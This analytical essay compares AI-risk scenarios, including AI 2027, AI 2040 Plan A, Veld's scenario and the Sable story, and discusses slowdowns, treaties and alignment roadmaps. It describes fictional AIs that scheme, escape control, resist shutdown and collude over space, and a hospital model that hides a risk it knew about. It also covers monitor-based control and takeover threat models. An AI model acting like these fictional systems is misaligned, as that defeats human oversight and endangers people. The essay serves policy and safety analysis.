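The threat to destroy the datacenters works best at deterring a complete collapse of the agreement. By 2036 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs and AI systems do most of the work, so carrying out the threat would wreck both economies. This gives each country a strong reason to comply, but also a strong reason not to carry out the threat over a small violation. If China hid a few thousand extra chips, an American president would probably complain and negotiate, so small violations could add up.

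Kill switches can't destroy knowledge. If companies publish ten years of research, both countries keep it after the agreement collapses, and a new race could be faster than the one they avoided in 2029. Davidson's objection is therefore strong even if every switch works, though the same knowledge might include better ways to align AI systems.

### Ten years of alignment work

Kokotajlo dismisses the idea that a few months could be enough for alignment. "You think you can do all this in three months?" he asked his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, and guessed that it would probably take more than a year. OpenBrain needs about three months in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, so he now seems to want much more time than that ending allows.

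He gives several reasons why time matters:

- Researchers may need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a model with a different design.
- Safe designs may be less efficient. Models that reason in unreadable numbers might be five times more efficient than models that reason in English, for example, and a company in a race would find it hard to give that up.
- Companies now train models on some coding tasks that no one can solve honestly, which rewards cheating. With less hurry, they could find and remove more of these tasks.

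In Plan A, AI systems gradually become more capable during the early 2030s, and the US and China stop raising the limit on AI capabilities in the middle of the decade. By then AI systems are about as good as the best human experts in nearly every field, but much faster and cheaper. Companies can still make more copies of them. The economy grows by about 85% in the year 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year because they fear that faster growth would be destabilizing.

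The alignment work begins with control, which means making an AI system safe to use even if it is misaligned. AI systems from several companies monitor every model, and other systems try to get past the monitors so that people can find their weak points. The datacenters have such slow outside connections that copying a model out over the network would take decades. Kokotajlo thinks control can work for human-level AI systems, because a human expert can still judge whether their work is right.

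Researchers then change the training, look at how the model's thinking changes, and try again. Kokotajlo hopes that a few years of this would produce honest, cooperative models that people understand fairly well. He doesn't expect a guarantee that they would stay honest in every new situation. But honest models could do alignment research without sabotaging it, which OpenBrain couldn't get Agent-4 to do.

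Plan A puts enormous amounts of AI labor on alignment only after this. Kokotajlo imagines a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, who would do 100 billion years' worth of human thinking in a year. They might develop new kinds of AI systems that can be proven to have certain properties, such as accepting correction. He thinks they could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, whereas human researchers alone probably couldn't do it in a decade.

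The figure of 100 billion years overstates how much alignment work would speed up, because experiments and human checking would still limit the pace, as they do at OpenBrain. Plan A's long pause at human level is valuable mainly because it gives people time to learn whether they can trust the AI researchers with work that nobody has fully checked.

In the scenario, AI research of all kinds uses about half of the world's AI chips in early 2029. Kokotajlo suggests a smaller step that governments could take earlier, which is to require companies to use 80% of their chips for customers and only 20% for research. By his rule of thumb, cutting research's share from half to a fifth would slow research by about a third. A limit on chips alone therefore wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, which helps explain why Plan A also has a ceiling on capabilities. Once the ceiling stops rising, companies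 can't use their research chips to build stronger models, so alignment research has much less competition for those chips.

Around 2040, if people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". The American president and the Chinese leader still make ordinary policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them. The AI systems then build superintelligence when they judge it is safe. Alexander says the scenario puts this in 2040 mostly to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems ask for that much time.

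Waiting is more dangerous before the handover. Plan A lets the pause continue until alignment is solved, but a covert project might succeed after a decade or so, and the deal might collapse sooner. If alignment took thirty years, leaders would have to choose between trusting AI systems they didn't fully understand and risking that the covert project would succeed.

### A roadmap for having much less time

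Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap as a supplement to Plan A, but it is mostly a plan for Plan C. One of the scenario's authors confirmed in the comments on *ai 2040 plan a* that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than Plan A does. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's condensed version, a responsible company has a lead of only 1 to 12 months over its competitors. Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough draft, and they divide it into four phases:

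1. **Preparation.** This lasts until AI makes the labor that goes into AI research about three times faster.
2. **Mitigation.** AI systems are now very useful for safety research, but they are also capable enough that scheming could do serious damage. The company gets as much safety work from them as it can while guarding against this.
3. **Pause.** The company stops making its models more capable and spends most of its lead on aligning them.
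4. **Handoff.** AI systems take over nearly all of the work, including building their successors and making strategic decisions.

The pause starts when models could automate AI research and safety research if people could trust them. Greenblatt and Larsen wait this long because more capable models do more safety research per month, and the company can pause for only a few months. The company may lose control of a model before the pause begins, but they accept some of that risk to have more time when AI labor is most useful.

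Plan A's long pause also comes at about the level where AI systems can do the work of top experts, but it lasts years instead of months. Many more people can study the models, and nobody has to save part of a lead for the end. In the roadmap, the company must hand over to its AI systems while it is still ahead, because they then need to outrun the competitors or find some way to stop them. Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the roadmap's most likely result, and they expect real companies to take a less careful approach.

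They also discuss an option they call "self immolation", in which the leading company stops, lets its competitors pass it, and puts everything into safety research that it can share with them. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. It would redirect all of one company's AI labor, but it would help little if the new leader ignored the research.

### The case for stopping completely

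MIRI's 2025 research agenda on AI governance describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. MIRI favors one in which countries build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then agree to halt. In another, the United States runs a national project to develop advanced AI first and control what everyone else does with it, much as Aschenbrenner expects. Governments could also continue with light regulation like today's, or countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. MIRI thinks every option except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

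Plan S in AI 2040 is a version of a halt in which nobody creates new AI systems, but existing ones stay in use and companies can keep building datacenters to run them. Kokotajlo thinks the continued use of existing systems would alone change the world about as much as the internet did over twenty years.

Alexander and his co-authors prefer Plan A mainly because they don't expect any agreement to last. He says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between America and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. He also worries that covert projects would eventually succeed, and that better chips and algorithms would one day let people train a dangerous system on hardware too small for inspectors to find. Another drawback of delay is that advanced AI might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war.

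Suppose an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it collapses is then about 43% within eleven years, the time from 2029 to 2040, and about 92% within fifty years. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows why a very long halt is hard to rely on. It also shows that Plan A, which involves building far more powerful AI in the meantime, could easily fail for the same reason.

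Supporters of a halt reply that its collapse would do less damage if the world had fewer chips. One commenter on *ai 2040 plan a* criticizes Plan S for letting chip factories keep growing, and would rather shrink them and ban research into more efficient chips. Hidden chips would also become less of a problem over time, as they wear out, their owners sell them, or someone reveals where they are. If the halt then collapsed, the race would restart slowly. By one estimate, heavy limits on chip supply could by themselves provide an extra 15 to 30 years.

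This is a good answer to the worry about collapse, and it also applies to Davidson's objection. Shrinking the supply of chips would slow any later explosion without anyone having to press a kill switch. But it would demand even more from governments than Plan A does. Supporters of a halt also accept that it would mean losing some benefits of AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian governments.

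The two sides disagree most about whether people can safely get alignment research from AI systems as capable as top human experts. If they can, a halt at today's level gives up billions of AI researchers that might solve alignment. If such systems would escape or quietly corrupt the research, Plan A would create and rely on an enormous number of them. Plan A's control measures would provide some evidence about this as the models improved, and the countries could stop at a lower level of capability if the measures began to fail. But they would need to notice the failure in time, and by then their economies would depend on AI systems even more than they do now.

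### Regulating at home first

Almost nothing important happens in Plan A until the deal with China. Soon after publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours and Lawfare that he would change that order. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to adopt matching rules, and negotiate if China races ahead.

He was partly responding to Richard Ngo, who argues that by presenting a deal with China as the way out, Plan A strengthens the belief that America can't slow down until China does. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right, and adds that many Americans already want strict regulation whatever other countries do. Some opponents will say that domestic rules must wait for China, but he doesn't find that politically realistic.

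If the American companies slowed down alone, they might also lose less of their six-month lead than expected. Kokotajlo says that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. Greenblatt and Larsen make a similar point in the roadmap. If Chinese companies advance mostly through leaked models and algorithms, the American companies could slow to the pace that China would manage by itself and lose almost none of their lead.

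This is a strong argument for acting before a deal only if the claim about Chinese progress is right. Otherwise, China could catch up in about six months. The order of the rules also matters. Total research transparency makes sense when both countries publish, but an American law requiring it before any deal would give Chinese companies the research with nothing in return. The United States could more easily introduce safety tests and limits on research computing power on its own.

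According to Frazier at Lawfare, Kokotajlo and his co-authors also changed their odds after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%. Most of the ten-point drop in Plan D therefore went to outcomes other than Plan A. A warning can make people abandon a full-speed race without making them much more likely to sign a treaty.

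Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if countries adopt Plan A, and calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone". With an 18% chance of adoption, there is about a 15% chance that the world both follows Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

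## What if rivals are level or no clear warning comes?

The slowdown in *AI 2027* depends on OpenBrain having no close American rival, and on Agent-4 setting off alarms and accepting its own shutdown. Two other stories remove some of these favorable conditions. Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain close American rivals and a model that resists. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe a company that never sees a reason to stop.

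### Three companies a month apart

At the start of 2027 in Veld's scenario, OpenBrain leads two companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by a month. DeepCent is more than six months behind but partly catches up by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

A one-month lead is too short for the slowdown in AI 2027, where OpenBrain needs about three months to build a trustworthy model as capable as Agent-4. If it tried that here while its rivals kept going, it would finish about two months behind both. The White House adds security staff and requirements at all three companies, which comply but don't slow down.

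The companies differ on whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. OpenBrain lets its model think in long lists of numbers, and NeuroMorph quickly copies it. Elaris tries the same thing, finds that bad behavior is harder to catch, and goes back to text. Elaris also has a commercial reason to go back, because its customers value its reputation for reliability.

Elaris keeps its models thinking in text until the summer. By then, this is so inefficient that Elaris is falling behind its rivals despite having more computing power. It uses NeuroMorph's latest research to train Elara-3, which thinks in numbers. Satisfied with the results, Elaris starts using the model for its own research. Elara-3 turns out to be mostly aligned, but OpenBrain was also satisfied with Agent-3, and nobody could easily have told at the time which company was right.

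Executives at the companies also argue about when to release their models. Some want to give the engineers more time to fix problems, but they lose to those who say that a company that isn't first to market won't attract the money to buy more chips.

### What a fatal accident changes

In May or June, NeuroMorph's model updates some hospital software and removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model knew about the risk and didn't tell anyone.

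NeuroMorph takes the model off the market. Congress passes a bill that requires companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for national security testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. NeuroMorph also raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain.

This redirection slows research surprisingly little. NeuroMorph had 96% of its computing power left for everything other than alignment and now has 91%. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb for computing power, that slows its research by less than 3%, or less than a day of progress each month. Even if OpenBrain raised its alignment share from 3% to 20%, its research would slow by only about 9%, or slightly less than three days a month.

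So a close race is a weak justification for spending only 3% on safety. It is a much stronger reason to keep using the best model rather than suspend it until the company knows whether the model is honest, because a month's pause would set the company back a month.

NeuroMorph's safety team has already found that an apparent improvement in an earlier model came largely from bad behavior becoming harder to catch. The next model looks better after more training, but the team can't rule out that the same thing has happened again. NeuroMorph keeps going and uses the model anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead and shows no sign of slowing down.

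### Why the President can shut down Agent-4

The memo about Agent-4 circulates inside OpenBrain at the end of September and reaches the New York Times on October 10. Elaris and NeuroMorph, which have already discussed joining forces to beat OpenBrain to superintelligence, now merge. They worry about OpenBrain's safety practices, but they also want to win.

The President wants more evidence, so he orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other, with the Department of Energy in charge. In a week, the two models run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 casts doubt on Elara-3, and the human scientists find the results ambiguous.

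The official report concludes that if either model is scheming, more training probably won't fix it, so its developer would have to start again with different methods. That conclusion would make a compromise like the one OpenBrain's CEO proposes in AI 2027 hard to defend.

Federal leaders are torn for the same reasons as the committee in AI 2027. The White House finally decides it can't let a model run if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4.

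Stopping one company is easier in Veld's scenario than in AI 2027, partly because Veld assumes a more competent government. Another reason is that a second company, Elaris, also has a strong model, which the President lets it keep running under strict controls. In AI 2027, suspending Agent-4 leaves America with much weaker systems. Evenly matched rivals make it harder for a company to stop by itself, but they can make it easier for a government to stop one of them.

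This works only if at least one company has a trustworthy model. Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of aligning its model, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 66%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 97%. Real companies use similar methods, so they would be more likely to succeed or fail together, and the spare model might have the same problem as the first.

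### What the delay costs

The President's order shuts down only the American copies of Agent-4, because Chinese hackers copied the model in early October, before the memo leaked. OpenBrain might have prevented the theft by suspending the model as soon as the memo circulated, but the government got involved too late to stop it.

DeepCent freezes its copy of Agent-4 too. But by then its own model has learned a lot from Agent-4, and in November America falls behind China for the first time. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Elaris then runs over 300,000 automated researchers and devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control.

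This is the largest redirection in the scenario. No American rival is left to take advantage of it, and a new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders makes the important decisions. But the President is also trying to overtake China. He picks Elaris partly because its model looks increasingly trustworthy, and he decides there is no more time to deliberate.

Meanwhile, Agent-4 has escaped and offered itself to other governments. America offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that refuse Agent-4 and accept inspections, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee. Over a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, turn down the offer and start using Agent-4.

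In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America continues. America has just regained a narrow lead, and its leaders are tempted to carry on. Elara-3 talks them out of it, which leads to a treaty.

Nobody has enough verification devices ready, so the treaty starts with crude measures. Countries shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. It takes most of a year to bring the datacenters back and replace the ban on AI research with a speed limit. As part of a secret bargain, the two misaligned AI systems get three-quarters of space.

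OpenBrain might have lost its one-month lead by pausing in September, but by January the United States has to accept a far larger slowdown on much worse terms.

### How well does this test a close race?

Veld's scenario doesn't test a race between level rivals very directly. Veld says he gave little weight to the effect of racing on safety spending, because OpenBrain already spends only 3% on alignment in AI 2027. Most of the differences from AI 2027 come from companies releasing powerful models earlier, which alarms the public, and from a wider variety of models. Elaris succeeds partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project team.

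He isn't confident about the ending either. He thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and wrote the version where the deal holds largely because that was easier to model.

In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks America might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. But he takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's war games.

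One reader doubts that four deaths in a hospital would change anything. They point out that AI comes last in polls of which issues matter, and guess that an accident would have to kill about 10,000 people to have that effect. Even then, they expect bad policy. This objection is serious because the deaths in Veld's scenario prepare the public and the government to react to the memo. But Congress had already been debating its bill for a long time, so the deaths only had to get it passed.

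### Galvanic sees no reason to stop

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic finishes training a model called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve very hard mathematical problems. The engineers are pleased with the results the next morning and train Sable further on its successes. They release it to corporate customers within days, and it eventually kills everyone.

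In the Sable scenario, no committee meets and nobody asks for a pause, because nobody sees anything in the run that would justify one. The developers do know some worrying things beforehand, including that Sable reasons in lists of numbers and that its training method is new. According to passages from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own video version, nobody knows in advance what the finished model will be able to do.

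Galvanic has also done some safety work. It trained its models not to escape, using half a dozen techniques that had all worked on earlier models. It has AI supervisors watching Sable and uses honeypots, traps that tempt a model to misbehave. The company can take reassurance from its methods' good record, but that record comes from weaker models that differ from Sable in important ways.

SuperSummary's account of the test mentions no rival that Galvanic fears, and competitors become important only later. But Yudkowsky and Soares think competition explains how real companies behave. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say executives take only the precautions that don't slow them down, and justify building dangerous systems with "Better me than them!"

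The scenario depicts Galvanic as fairly careful so that readers won't blame the disaster on an unusually reckless company. Its writers expect the most reckless companies to be much worse, and those are the ones that matter, because superintelligence still gets built if three companies refuse and a fourth goes ahead. Even if each of the four had a 90% chance of stopping and decided independently, the chance that they all stopped would be about 66%.

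The supplement also answers the opposite complaint, that Galvanic is too careless. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this carelessness one of the weakest points in the story, meaning one of the best places to prevent its outcome. Galvanic could have used fewer chips, or waited years for a mature science of alignment. A company paranoid enough to catch Sable scheming would shut it down, perhaps try three other plans, see more warning signs and then give up. They think it should also argue publicly for shutting down every AI company, including itself.

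It would be a mistake to keep trying new ideas until the warning signs stopped, because some models will pass by luck. Suppose that every model a company trains is misaligned and that its tests miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five models passes is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

With ten models, the chance is about 89%. A company that tried ten times and released the model that passed would probably release a misaligned one, and could truthfully say that the model had passed its tests.

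Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending of their story, not the path to it. They think a careful company would also fail, but later. The story assumes that alignment is as difficult as they believe, so anyone who disagrees with them about that has little reason to accept this conclusion.

### Would people notice such a system?

In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to how suddenly Sable becomes dangerous. Sable gets much smarter when it runs on more chips, through a technique that he doesn't think existed in 2025. He considers this an extra assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't justified. It turns a world where competing AI systems improve over years into one where a single system becomes dangerous at a specific moment. AI 2027, by contrast, gives developers some time to catch models in the early stages of danger. Alexander suspects Yudkowsky and Soares would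 reply that developers would waste that time.

AI in Context's video leaves out the new technique. Its version of Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, like current models but more capable. The plot can therefore work without the assumption Alexander dislikes, though it may still be unlikely.

Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that people would probably be more alert than the Sable scenario assumes. In that scenario, Sable can solve perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics by the time it appears, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing before release and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this seriously implausible. He expects job losses, scams and other visible disruptions to alarm people well before superintelligence.

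He also thinks developers could make such a system easier to catch by treating unreadable reasoning as a warning sign in itself, improving their security, and having cheap AI models continuously review what stronger models write and remember. These are reasonable ideas, and developers would give up much less by adopting most of them than by pausing. But the company in AI 2027 has monitors and gets warnings from them, and it still nearly carries on.

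The AI systems might also be less united than in the stories. Kraus notes that there could be billions of capable AI agents by then, and some might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep any of them on our side, so the agents could cooperate with each other instead. Kraus answers that alignment might be easier than they suggest and wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

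Veld's scenario falls between these views. Two misaligned systems cooperate, while Elara-3 sides with people. The alliance lasts only because neither partner can take over alone, and either would betray the other if it could. People could in principle exploit that, but Washington learns of the theft that made the alliance possible too late to prevent it.

Kraus's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is over whether developers can learn safely from weaker systems. They think a method that works on AI systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that could. Kraus asks why there should be such a clean break. If capabilities grow smoothly, each generation could help align a slightly stronger one, and warnings should appear along the way.

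However, smooth growth may not leave much time to act on warnings. At OpenBrain's September pace in AI 2027, warnings that would have been two years apart with human researchers would be about two weeks apart. A team that needed a month to investigate the first warning could not act on it before the second arrived. Kraus's approach may therefore still require somebody to slow down.

### Three ways to miss the decision

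The people in these scenarios fail to slow down in time for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

Leaders can see a warning and overrule it, as OpenBrain's do when they read the memo about Agent-4 and carry on because of their rivals. More evidence would help only if it was strong enough to change their minds. Changing who decides, or how much a company loses by pausing, would probably help more. Staff could have the power to start an emergency pause, or a government could make all the leading companies pause together so that none fell behind the others.

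Outsiders can overrule a company only if they know what to stop. Fortune (2026) criticized Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could end humanity, for naming no project that regulators could shut down, publishing no emails and proposing no legislation. It judged him "more likely to create anxiety than change". A former employee may not be free to publish internal emails, however. The leaked memo in Veld's scenario is much more useful than Coxon's warning because it is about one model at one company.

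**The warning is ambiguous.** NeuroMorph can't tell whether its model has improved or merely looks better, and the government's scientists can't interpret the tests of Agent-4. Independent checks can help. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker describes how Anthropic had its report on the risk from misalignment reviewed by a separate internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR saw a less redacted version and could request information. Both reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

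Reviewers who agree that a risk is low make the decision easy. They would help less with Agent-4, where the experts might study everything and still be unsure, so someone also needs to decide in advance how much doubt is enough to stop. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is misaligned, $L$ the harm from continuing to run it if it is, and $S$ the harm from shutting down an honest model. If a shutdown fully prevents $L$, stopping is better when

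$$p > \frac{S}{S + L}.$$

If losing control of the model would be ten times as bad as needlessly shutting it down, stopping makes sense whenever the probability of losing control is above about 9%. The White House's standard of "more likely than not" is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Someone who thinks that losing to China would be almost as bad as losing control of AI might accept that standard, but most people who worry about extinction would want to stop at a much lower probability.

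Galvanic's engineers see a successful test and get no warning, so protecting whistleblowers or giving staff the power to pause wouldn't help them. They would need precautions that apply even when everything looks fine, such as limits on how many chips a new kind of model may use or how much more capable it may be than the last one. Smaller steps would also give developers a better chance of seeing a warning while they could still act on it. But the limits would delay many harmless models too. Companies in a close race would have a strong reason to ignore voluntary limits, so governments would probably have to impose them.

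Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and halt development now. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that a system capable of killing everyone won't first make a clumsy mistake that gives people a second chance. Any earlier disaster would probably involve a much weaker system, and companies could interpret it in a way that suits them. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might say they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics.

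They also doubt that a shock would produce a sensible response unless people had prepared one. Covid killed millions, and experts still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory, yet governments have mostly not stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the September 11 attacks, America overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials already wanted to do.

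Veld's scenario supports them on this point. Congress responds to the hospital deaths with a bill it had already been debating, and Veld notes that the treaty's verification works only because people had invested in it beforehand. People can prepare laws and inspection devices before they agree on how dangerous AI is, and both would be useful even if the first clear warning came from a fairly weak system.

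## Which conditions separate redirecting from racing?

The scenarios differ in who slows down, when, and whether it helps. The table compares them at the point where somebody could move AI labor to alignment.

| Scenario | Trigger | Who decides | Institution | Lead | Where the AI labor goes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Leaked memo about Agent-4 | Committee, 6–4 to continue | Joint board of company leaders and officials | Two months over China | A successor loyal to Agent-4 | Almost everyone dies |
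| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The same memo | Committee, 6–4 to slow down | The same board | Two months over China, gone by December | Models that people can read, then aligned ones | People survive, and a small committee holds great power |
| Situational Awareness | Ambiguous warning signs | Head of the project | Government project | Up to two years over China, if the plan works | Alignment, if the head agrees | Left open |
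| Veld's scenario | Leaked memo, then inconclusive tests | US President | White House, later a committee | One month over American rivals | 20% of one company's computing power goes to alignment and control | A treaty, with most of space going to misaligned AI systems |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Election after alarming incidents | US President and Chinese leaders | Verified agreement | Months over China, largely given up | Control, then years of alignment research | Superintelligence around 2040 |
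| Anthropic's 2028, preferred version | None | Nobody | Chip controls | 12–24 months over China | No move to alignment | America's lead keeps growing |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | None | Galvanic, without seeing a choice | Private company | Plays no part in the test | Hard mathematics, then customers | Everyone dies |

People successfully move AI labor to alignment in only three of these seven rows: AI 2027's slowdown ending, Veld's scenario and Plan A. (Agent-4 does plenty of alignment research in the race ending too, but for its own benefit.)

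### Is a trigger enough?

The two endings of *AI 2027* have the same memo, evidence, committee and lead. Eight of the ten committee members vote the same way in both, four on each side, and the other two decide the outcome. The memo and evidence are therefore not enough by themselves to cause redirection. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also find the race ending more plausible, so they presumably expect such a trigger to fail more often than it works.

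Redirecting seems to require a trigger in these stories, since nobody redirects in the two scenarios that lack one. But the trigger doesn't have to be proof of misalignment. OpenBrain gets proof only after it slows down, the tests in Veld's scenario are inconclusive, and Plan A starts with an election. All three redirections follow a public alarm, which makes politicians respond to a problem that companies had been handling privately.

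A rule that someone adopted in advance could do the same job without any publicity. Nobody in the table slows down because of one.

### Does the decision have to come from outside?

Every redirection in the table needs someone from outside the company. OpenBrain's leaders won't suspend Agent-4 by themselves, but a committee that includes officials can vote to slow down. Unlike a chief executive, a president can also stop the company's competitors.

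Outsiders often choose to race, though. The committee in the race ending also includes officials, and the President turns down China's offer of a pause. Giving the decision to the government removes domestic competition as a reason to race, but a president worries about a foreign rival much as a chief executive worries about a domestic one.

Insiders still matter in AI 2027 and Veld's scenario, where outsiders act because researchers inside OpenBrain have collected evidence and someone has leaked it. A government that took over the decision but drove those researchers away could find it harder to tell when to use its new authority.

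### Does the lead have to exist already?

Neither of the two scenarios with the longest leads shows anyone using the lead for alignment. The redirections happen when leads are short or when a country has agreed to give up its lead.

This is weak evidence against long leads, because Aschenbrenner and Anthropic were mostly arguing for getting a lead, and their scenarios end before anyone has to use it. A longer lead would still make any given slowdown easier, but in the scenarios that include a reason to slow down, a much shorter lead is enough.

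In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the committee decides to slow down, and the government then increases the lead by giving rivals' chips to a company that is already investigating its own models. Aschenbrenner would build the lead first, which would probably make slowing down harder, since his project would be designed to win.

Thomas Larsen described Plan A to Axios as development spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. If this keeps China from using an American slowdown to get ahead, America has much less need for a lead to slow down safely.

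### Does redirection last?

In the slowdown ending, the redirection of AI labor to alignment lasts about four months, until the President goes back to racing. The committee had slowed down mainly because of misalignment, and it still faced a rival when that concern weakened.

In Plan A, the slowdown lasts from 2029 to about 2040. It continues after one alignment problem is solved because both countries have agreed on a limit and can check that it is being followed. This suggests that a slowdown in response to one bad model will probably end when developers fix or replace that model. If later models need more time, as they do in AI 2027, the slowdown must depend on something that stays in place after the first problem is solved.

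### Greenblatt's scale of political will

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, offered a more general way to compare such situations. He sorted them into plans A to D, mainly by how hard the world is trying to prevent an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Plan D as roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. It describes Plan A as a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown.

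Greenblatt tentatively estimates that the risk of AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. If both figures are right, replacing Plan D with Plan A removes about 84% of the risk:

$$\frac{45 - 7}{45} \approx 84\%.$$

The essay attributes most of this reduction to political will, partly because it gets companies to use safety measures and partly because it gives researchers time to develop them. This may overstate the effect of political will, because the figures are conditional and the worlds they compare could differ in other ways. For example, countries may be more likely to agree on Plan A if early models misbehave in obvious ways, and obvious misbehavior is also easier to study and fix. Some of the 38-point gap would then come from the type of AI developed rather than from how hard people tried.

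Greenblatt estimates a 45% chance of AI takeover in a world that tries as little as ours does. Such a world would still avoid takeover slightly more often than not, so the takeover in AI 2027's race ending is not the only plausible outcome.

Plans B and C lie between these ends. AI 2040's own Plans B ("fight China") and C ("burn the lead") aren't identical to Greenblatt's, but they give a rough idea of the middle of the scale. On that reading, the scenarios fit roughly as follows:

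- AI 2027's race ending is close to Plan D throughout. OpenBrain even has ten alignment researchers with access to its best model, which matches Greenblatt's picture almost exactly.
- The slowdown ending starts at Plan D. The vote turns it into something like Plan C, and the seizure of rivals' chips and the cyberattacks on DeepCent move it toward Plan B.
- Aschenbrenner's project would be a version of Plan B if its leaders used the lead for alignment. If they didn't, it would be Plan D with better security.
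- Veld's scenario goes from Plan D to a treaty that resembles Plan A, but the countries reach it during a military crisis and without enough verification devices.
- Galvanic is at Plan D at best, since its safety staff see nothing to object to.
- Anthropic's preferred version of 2028 is hard to place. The government tries hard to hold China back, which belongs to Plan B, but nobody slows down.

The last case points to a weakness in any single scale of political will, because a government can care a great deal about winning and very little about alignment. Chip controls, security and a large budget would look like strong political will whether the priority was winning or alignment, but only the second would lead to a redirection. Most of the scenarios also move along the scale as they unfold, so it is often useful to ask what would move the world one step further at a given moment.

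### Five scenarios from a policy institute

The scenarios in the table come mostly from people who worry about misaligned superintelligence, so they were likely to reach this choice. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote a wider set for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They varied how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and gave each of five scenarios two endings. They say they aren't predicting any one outcome. *The future of AI*, also from the Centre for Future Generations, presents the set as a way for policymakers to test their policies against different futures.

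| Scenario | Does the choice arise? | Who makes it? | What happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | No | Nobody | Companies run short of data and funding |
| Big AI | No | Nobody | Three American companies compete over products |
| Diplomacy | Yes | The American and Chinese presidents | Both limit public releases and continue internal research |
| Arms Race | Yes, when China proposes a pause | The US government, which refuses | China invades or blockades Taiwan |
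| Take-off | Yes, when a competitor asks for a slowdown | The government and the leading company, which both carry on | AI systems come to run most of the world |

In Plateau, AI systems stay too unreliable for anyone to hand them alignment research. If the leading company had given them half its chips for this work, it would have gained very little. One of Plateau's endings has a breakthrough, but the trouble that follows comes from criminals using free models, and governments respond with cybersecurity and a ban on publishing large models.

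Big AI is a more serious challenge to the other scenarios, because the redirections in the main table all rely on a government that can overrule a company. In Big AI, AI systems speed up research by only 50% and still cannot do original science. By mid-2027, three companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI, and they care more about keeping customers than about building the most capable model. In one ending, they get the European Union to weaken its data rules by threatening to leave, then use the same threat against American states. Officials might see a danger and still be unable to act, because too much of the economy would stop working if the companies withdrew.

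### What Diplomacy adds about triggers

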